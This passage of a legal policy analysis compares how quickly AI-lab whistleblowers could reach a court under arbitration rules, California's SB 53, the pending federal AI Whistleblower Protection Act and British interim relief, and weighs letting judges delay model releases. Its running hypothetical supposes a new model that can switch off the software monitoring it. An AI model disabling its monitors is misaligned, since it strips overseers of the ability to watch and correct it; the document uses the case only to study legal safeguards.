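In California, a worker can move her claim from arbitration to court if the employer doesn't pay the arbitration fees within 30 days of their due date. The California Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), but only by interpreting it to excuse employers whose late payment was not willful, grossly negligent or fraudulent.

Some lawsuits can also proceed despite an arbitration agreement. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's agreement does not bind a government agency that never signed it, so California's attorney general could sue the same company in open court. Under the Private Attorneys General Act, an employer can force a worker to arbitrate the part of her claim that concerns violations against her, but in *Adolph v. Uber Technologies* (2023) the California Supreme Court held that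 a worker can still sue in court over violations against colleagues. That could matter in a case about a missing reporting channel, though it wouldn't get the evaluator her job back.

### Emergency orders while the arbitrator decides

The hardest open question is which test an employee who must arbitrate has to meet to get SB 53's early injunction, the act's most useful remedy for someone who has just lost her job. Section 1281.8 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a person who must arbitrate ask a court for a temporary order, but she has to show that the arbitrator's award might be "ineffectual" without it. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

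The evaluator would argue that she satisfies both tests, because an order reinstating her in two years would be of little use if the company had already released the model and disbanded her team. The company would argue that back pay can make up for the delay. No court appears to have decided how the two provisions interact, or whether SB 53's rule that an appeal doesn't suspend the injunction still applies when the rest of the case is in arbitration.

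The evaluator's contract may itself settle whether she can seek an emergency order in court. Companies often reserve the right to seek these orders so that a judge can stop a departing employee from taking trade secrets to a competitor. If the clause gives both sides that right, she can use it too. If it gives the right only to the company, she can cite it as evidence that the whole agreement is unfair. Some arbitration providers can also appoint an emergency arbitrator within days, but she would need a court to enforce the arbitrator's order if the company ignored it.

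If a judge refuses to send the case to arbitration, the company can appeal and delay it further. In federal court, *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) requires the judge to pause the case until the appeal ends, and it is unsettled whether the judge could still reinstate the evaluator during the pause. In California state court, such an appeal no longer automatically pauses the case, because the state changed its rule in 2024. An evaluator who has a choice would therefore do better to sue in California state court and leave out any federal claim that would let the company move the case to federal court.

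## How a direct route to court could be designed

Lawmakers who want AI-lab employees to reach a judge sooner can copy several existing laws, which differ by months in how soon anyone can issue an order. Suppose an evaluator at a large developer finds that a new model can switch off the software that monitors it. On day 0, she reports this to her manager and to an official listed in the relevant statute. The company fires her on day 5 and releases the model on day 30.

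### One case under five laws

The table follows her case under the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal contractor law, SB 53, British interim relief and an imaginary statute that lets her go straight to court. The dates depend on these assumptions:

- The evaluator meets each law's conditions and has not signed an arbitration agreement. In the British case she works in London.
- She finds a lawyer quickly and files on day 10.
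- Agencies use all the time the law gives them.
- A judge needs three days to make an emergency order and 30 days to rule after hearing both sides. These are estimates, not legal deadlines.
- The imaginary statute uses SB 53's reasonable-cause test, requires a ruling within 14 days, and lets the judge delay a release as well as reinstate a worker.

| Law | First day she can ask a judge or tribunal | Earliest binding order | Likelier date | What the order could do |
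|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Day 191 | Day 70, from the Labor Department | Day 161 or later from the department, or about day 221 from a court | Give her job back |
| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Day 221 | Day 220, from the agency that awarded the contract | About day 251, from a court | Give her job back |
| SB 53 | Day 10 | Day 13 | About day 40 | Give her job back while the case runs |
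| UK interim relief | Day 10, with a deadline of day 12 | Day 17, because the employer gets seven days' notice | Day 40 or later | Give her job back, or keep her on full pay |
| Imaginary direct-access statute | Day 10 | Day 13 | Day 24 | Give her job back and delay the release |

The Labor Department could reinstate her by day 70 only if its investigators met their 60-day limit and ruled in her favor. If they took 151 days, the average age of OSHA's open investigations in September 2025, the date would be day 161. The company has 20 days to answer a complaint, so when the model ships, the department may have little more than a letter from each side. Once she reaches federal court, a judge could in theory issue an emergency order within three days, but would normally want proof of irreparable harm, and lost pay seldom qualifies.

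The process is much faster in California and Britain. A California judge could put the evaluator back at work 17 days before the release, in time to check whether anyone had fixed the fault and to report it again if no one had. A British company that refuses to take her back only has to keep paying her. But under the bill and all three laws in force, the company can still release the model on day 30.

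These dates also depend on how quickly she finds a lawyer. If that takes until day 25, she will have missed the British deadline, and the earliest California order would come two days before the release.

### Agency first, or straight to court

The best argument for starting with an agency is cost. A fired worker can complain to OSHA by telephone, without a lawyer or a fee, and an investigator then collects evidence that the worker would otherwise have to pay a lawyer to obtain. Even highly paid staff may be unable to pay for a lawsuit if much of their pay is in shares they can't sell. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposed amendments to the federal bill, cites self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

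Agencies also screen out weak claims, which spares employers the expense of a trial. But OSHA's auditors found that nearly all the investigations they checked in its western region were incomplete, and incomplete investigations will lead agencies to reject some sound claims too.

A direct route to court would still have filters against weak claims. A judge can dismiss a claim that would fail even if everything in it were true, and lawyers who work for a share of the award turn down cases they expect to lose. Direct access would not overwhelm the courts either. Federal district courts receive around 300,000 civil cases a year, while OSHA docketed 3,352 whistleblower complaints in fiscal 2025 under all its laws together. If all of those complaints had gone straight to court, the caseload would have grown by about 1%.

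The Labor Department's investigators know about retaliation rather than AI, but this matters less than it first appears because a retaliation claim is mostly about why the company fired someone. Technical knowledge matters far more to a safety complaint, which the department's whistleblower staff don't decide.

A single agency might apply the law more consistently than hundreds of trial judges. Sarbanes-Oxley has brought little of that consistency, because workers can move their cases from the Labor Department to a court that doesn't have to defer to the department's findings, and appeals courts ultimately decide what the law means in both kinds of case.

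The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defends the usual compromise, in which workers take a claim to the department first and can go to court after 180 days. The Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the department can decide a claim in full, and that the option of going to court protects workers from long delays and gives them a jury. It adds that Congress has used the same model for tax and car-safety whistleblowers. A familiar model helps a bill that needs votes from both parties, but six months is too long a wait for someone worried about a release in four weeks.

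Direct access to court probably would not bring a final judgment sooner, although its supporters usually say it is faster. Federal civil cases that reach trial typically take about three years, compared with roughly two for all three stages at the Labor Department, and Trevor Murray was facing a new trial thirteen years after UBS fired him. Direct access saves time only in the first weeks, and only if the judge can grant interim relief under a test that a worker can meet.

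A better reason to let employees go directly to court is that federal judges are more independent of the president. The president can dismiss the labor secretary, who appoints the department's judges and the members of its review board. A federal district judge has life tenure and needs nobody's permission to hear the case. This independence matters most when the developer is close to the administration or sells it the model in question.

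Employers have more reason to worry about juries. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Some jurors may want to punish a developer for what it builds, whatever its reason for firing the worker. A judge can tell jurors to ignore their views of what the developer builds and can reduce an excessive award, though neither remedy is perfect. Employers also gain something from a jury trial, since several have argued in court that the Constitution guarantees them one.

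The evidence favors making the agency complaint optional. A worker without money could use the department's investigators, and one facing a release date could go directly to a judge. The law could require a worker who sues to drop her agency complaint, so that the employer doesn't face two cases at once.

### The length of the wait, and ways to end it early

If Congress insists on an agency stage, it could make the wait shorter than 180 days. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, for example, a worker can sue 60 days after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination. Sixty days is also the time the law already gives OSHA to investigate. With a 60-day wait, the evaluator could sue on day 71, four months earlier than under the bill but still six weeks after the release.

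Two senators have proposed much shorter deadlines for reporting the safety information itself. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would give the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report anything that presents an acute national security risk. The secretary of defense would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. If the fault the evaluator found qualified and the company reported it, Congress could know by day 10, around the time she filed her retaliation claim. A retaliation claim takes longer to decide because someone has to hear both sides, but an agency can do much of that work in 60 days.

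A short deadline for the agency to decide doesn't help a worker whose complaint it quickly rejects, so an AI law would also need the 90-day clause from the food and product safety laws.

The law could also let an agency release a claim, so that the employee can sue, as soon as the agency knows it will miss its deadline. The EEOC's rules allow this for some discrimination claims that would otherwise have to wait 180 days. In *Martini v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission had no power to release a claim early, but some other appeals courts have allowed early release. Congress could avoid that dispute by explicitly granting the power in the statute.

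The pending bill has no trigger that would open the courts specifically when an agency cannot act, and none of the published amendments discussed below would add one. A good trigger would depend on facts that anyone can check. It might open the courts after 30 days without a board quorum, agency funding, or an investigator assigned to the complaint. California's AB 288 used a vaguer test. It let the state board step in if the federal board had lost its independence, and a company could have disputed that for a year.

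A federal trigger would avoid the objection that stopped AB 288, because Congress can open federal courts to claims it creates. It would also satisfy Justice Thomas's point in *Margolin* that only Congress can let workers bypass a broken board. The trigger's quorum provision would do little for AI employees unless Congress gave their claims to a board, because the Labor Department has a single head and so needs no quorum. The funding and staffing provisions would matter more for them.

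A direct route to court also needs rules that protect related claims from expiring. In *Johnson v. Railway Express Agency* (1975), the Supreme Court held that filing a charge with the EEOC did not pause the deadline for a separate race-discrimination claim based on the same events. An evaluator who waits for the Labor Department could lose a state-law claim in the same way. A statute can prevent this by pausing the deadlines for related claims while the agency has the case, and by counting a complaint as on time if it was sent to the wrong office before the deadline. Employers can reasonably ask for an outer limit, because witnesses forget and companies delete old messages.

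Before suing, a worker would still have to complain to the Labor Department, presumably within 90 days, and the department would tell her employer. This limits the advantage of the bill's long time limits, which the National Whistleblower Center praises because they let a worker find another job before she sues in public.

### Interim relief during the agency stage

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to allow an injunction as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated. This would help the evaluator more than any change to the time limits. But they suggest copying section 98.7 of California's Labor Code, which lets the state's labor commissioner ask a court for the order. Under the Mine Act, their federal precedent, a fired miner is reinstated quickly unless the complaint is frivolous, but the labor secretary has to apply for the order. Neither model helps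 if the agency doesn't act. It would be better to copy SB 53, which lets the worker ask the judge herself.

The wording of the test is just as important. The National Labor Relations Board had obtained a court order reinstating fired Starbucks workers in Memphis by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken labor law. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the usual, stricter test for an injunction unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If an AI law provided only that a court "may grant injunctive relief", the evaluator would have to prove irreparable harm. The law should set out the reasonable-cause test and allow her to use it while her agency complaint is pending.

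Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her report, an idea they take from a California law, SB 497. The company fired the evaluator five days after her report, so it would have to give another reason for firing her, and she could probably show reasonable cause at once.

Employers can object that someone who expects to lose her job could send in a hurried report to gain that protection, and some people will. A company with dated records of earlier performance problems could rebut the presumption. Where there is a real dispute over whether a worker mishandled secrets, the law could let the judge restore her pay without returning her to work, as British tribunals can.

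### Whether a judge may act on the danger

Letting a judge delay a model's release is a much bigger step than letting a judge reinstate a worker. The judge would need a legal test, and federal waste law offers one, "imminent and substantial endangerment," that can be met even when no one has broken a rule.

Standing is harder to arrange, because a federal court would probably dismiss the evaluator's suit even if the statute authorized it. A state could have its own courts hear such cases. Congress could copy the False Claims Act and assign her part of the government's claim, but that act concerns money, and it is uncertain whether such an assignment would support an order to delay a model.

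Congress could instead give the employee a right to a written answer from a named official within a few days, and let her sue the official to get it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that people suffer an injury when they can't get information that a statute entitles them to. The answer might be no, but the official would have to give it before the release.

Congress has shown that it will let outsiders sue over an administration's inaction if the subject is popular enough. On 2 December 2026 the Senate passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act II by unanimous consent, a day after the House approved it by 419 votes to 4. According to IBTimes UK's *Senate Republicans Ignore White House Plea to Block Epstein Files Bill* (2026), the bill would let Jeffrey Epstein's survivors, members of Congress and state attorneys general challenge the Justice Department over records it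 withheld. The White House had not said whether President Trump would sign it. An AI law could also specify who may sue. However, members of Congress often lack standing, and an evaluator worried about the public has a less personal stake than survivors seeking records about themselves.

The developers' strongest objection is that a judge might stop a release on thin evidence. A recent case gives some idea of the harm this could do, although the government acted in that case, not a court. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. By the end of the month, Lau and colleagues report, the Commerce Department had fully rescinded the controls, but customers had lost access for weeks.

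Waiting for certainty also carries risks. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an evidence dilemma in which an early response may lock in policies that don't work and a late one may leave the public exposed. The report is about legislation, but a judge faces the same dilemma more acutely when a release is three weeks away.

A statute could reduce the risk by limiting the first orders. On day 13 the judge could order the developer to preserve its test records and let an independent expert examine the monitoring software. By day 24 the judge would decide whether to delay the release by up to 14 days. A 14-day delay ordered on day 24 would end on day 38, making the model eight days late. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million in eight days, and the new model would account for only part of that. Any longer delay would require a full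 hearing and stronger evidence.

A federal judge normally requires the person who asks for an injunction to post a bond that covers the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. No employee could post a bond large enough to cover a developer's losses, so the statute would have to waive the requirement. Developers could fairly ask for something in return, such as a rule that anyone who knowingly misleads the court must pay the developer's legal costs. Developers might also argue that delaying a model restrains speech, and the court would then have to consider a constitutional question in an emergency hearing.

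Judges can already appoint their own technical experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but rarely do. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so. The process can also be slow. A panel of scientists that a federal judge appointed in 1996 to study the safety of silicone breast implants took about two years to report.

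An AI court would need a list of experts who had already agreed to serve and could report within days. Neutral experts would be difficult to find because many specialists work or have worked for a developer, or depend on one for access to its models, and government testers answer to the administration that may have refused to act. The judge could require each expert to disclose such ties and let both sides object. In a plain retaliation case, the court would usually not need an expert, because the evaluator only has to show that her belief was reasonable.

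### Leaks and rivals

A direct route to court creates a new way for secrets to leak. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights and algorithms by hiring one of the competitor's employees. Such a law could also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability that others could then copy.

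Sealed filing would solve much of this. The evaluator would file a complaint that the public could not read, and the judge would release a version without the technical details once both sides had commented. The company would need to see the complaint from the start, unlike in a False Claims Act case, because a court can't fairly delay a company's product for weeks without telling the company why. The seal should eventually end for everything except real secrets and dangerous details, so that developers don't get the same privacy in a public court as they would in arbitration.

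Competitors could also misuse a direct route to court. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, a competitor of his own company, showed how far a rival can pursue a grievance about another developer's mission in court. A safety statute could limit the right to sue to people who had authorized access to the system they are complaining about, and require them to disclose who is paying for the case. It could also bar a worker's new employer from seeing the evidence. Banning suits by anyone who now works for a competitor would go too far, because most fired researchers will find their next job at one.

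### What the published proposals would settle

Most published proposals concern who gets protection and how much, and leave the bill's path to court unchanged. Sayidali and colleagues found three gaps in the federal bills in August 2026, none of which concerns the 180-day wait.

One gap in the law is that AI has no equivalent of the SEC's ban on agreements that silence whistleblowers. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar ban for AI would settle whether an employee can object to a contract before she reports anything, but not who can enforce the ban. If only an agency can, she still has no remedy when the agency cannot act, so Congress should let workers challenge the clause in court themselves.

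Another gap concerns outside testers, some of whom work unpaid and depend on access that a developer can cut off. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, which leaves out a researcher who probes a public model on her own initiative. They would also let the people they add to the law's coverage go directly to federal court where a Labor Department complaint is "not appropriate" for them. Oddly, a tester from an outside firm might then sue on day 10, while the developer's own evaluator, who had found the same fault, waited until day 191. Letting both sue immediately would be the sensible way to remove the difference.

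The last gap is equity. Developers often control when employees can sell their shares through company-run buying rounds. Sayidali and colleagues would expressly define clawing back those shares as retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues would count equity in the back pay that the bill doubles. Either change would spare a worker an argument over what her shares were worth, and the first would give a judge a clear basis for freezing a clawback during the case.

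Gitau and colleagues also propose deleting the bill's requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. They argue that the requirement would make workers prove two things and give employers a defence, since almost any response might look appropriate. Deleting it would also remove any doubt about a warning like the evaluator's, sent on day 0.

The plan for fines needs more work. The labor secretary could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a developer with revenue of $5 billion. But the secretary would impose the fine after a hearing inside the department, much like the arrangement the Supreme Court rejected for the SEC in *Jarkesy*. A court could impose the same fine without that problem.

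The proposal would also protect workers who go public when official channels have failed, when using them would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. In any of these cases, the evaluator could speak to a newspaper before day 30, as long as she left out classified information. Official channels would have an unspecified "reasonable period" to act, but a specific time limit would be more useful to her.

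Lawfare, a website on national security law, has published work that mainly supports the bill as it stands. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, first published there, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that the bill places little burden on companies because they only have to refrain from retaliating. They note that even some opponents of regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, have reacted favorably to bills of this kind. Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a podcast episode with Bullock, makes the same case for a light-touch law. Their argument holds for faster retaliation suits but not for a power to delay releases, which would impose a real burden and could lose the support they describe. Congress might do better to pass the two in separate bills.

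The Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works, wants any federal law to include an official channel for reporting AI risks, perhaps at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It reasons that staff who already handle sensitive information could protect trade secrets and would know how to respond to a warning.

| Proposal | Choices it would settle | Choices it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
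| Sayidali and colleagues | Whether a silencing agreement is itself a violation; whether outside testers have protection; whether clawing back equity is retaliation | The 180-day wait, interim relief, and orders on the danger |
| Gitau and colleagues | The test for interim relief; direct suits by outside testers; a presumption of retaliation for 90 days; when a worker can go public | The 180-day wait for employees, a quorum trigger, and orders on the danger |
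| Institute for Law & AI | Which office receives safety reports | How soon a worker can sue |
| Bullock and Arnold | None beyond the bill | Interim relief, a quorum trigger, and orders on the danger |
| National Whistleblower Center | Agency first, with a jury trial available after 180 days | Interim relief and a quorum trigger |

The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* has advanced further than any of these bills. Senator Grassley's office (2026) says that the Senate has passed it. It would protect contractors' employees from reprisals ordered by federal officials, so it could help the evaluator if the Defense Department had told the developer to get rid of her.

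Congress could make some workers worse off if it overrides state law when it creates a federal route, whichever design it chooses. MacKenzie reports in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption* that in December 2025 more than a dozen members of the whistleblower community asked Congress not to override state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protections, important as those protections are. If Congress replaced SB 53's right to sue with the procedure in the pending bill, the earliest possible order returning the evaluator to work would come on day 70 instead of day 13.
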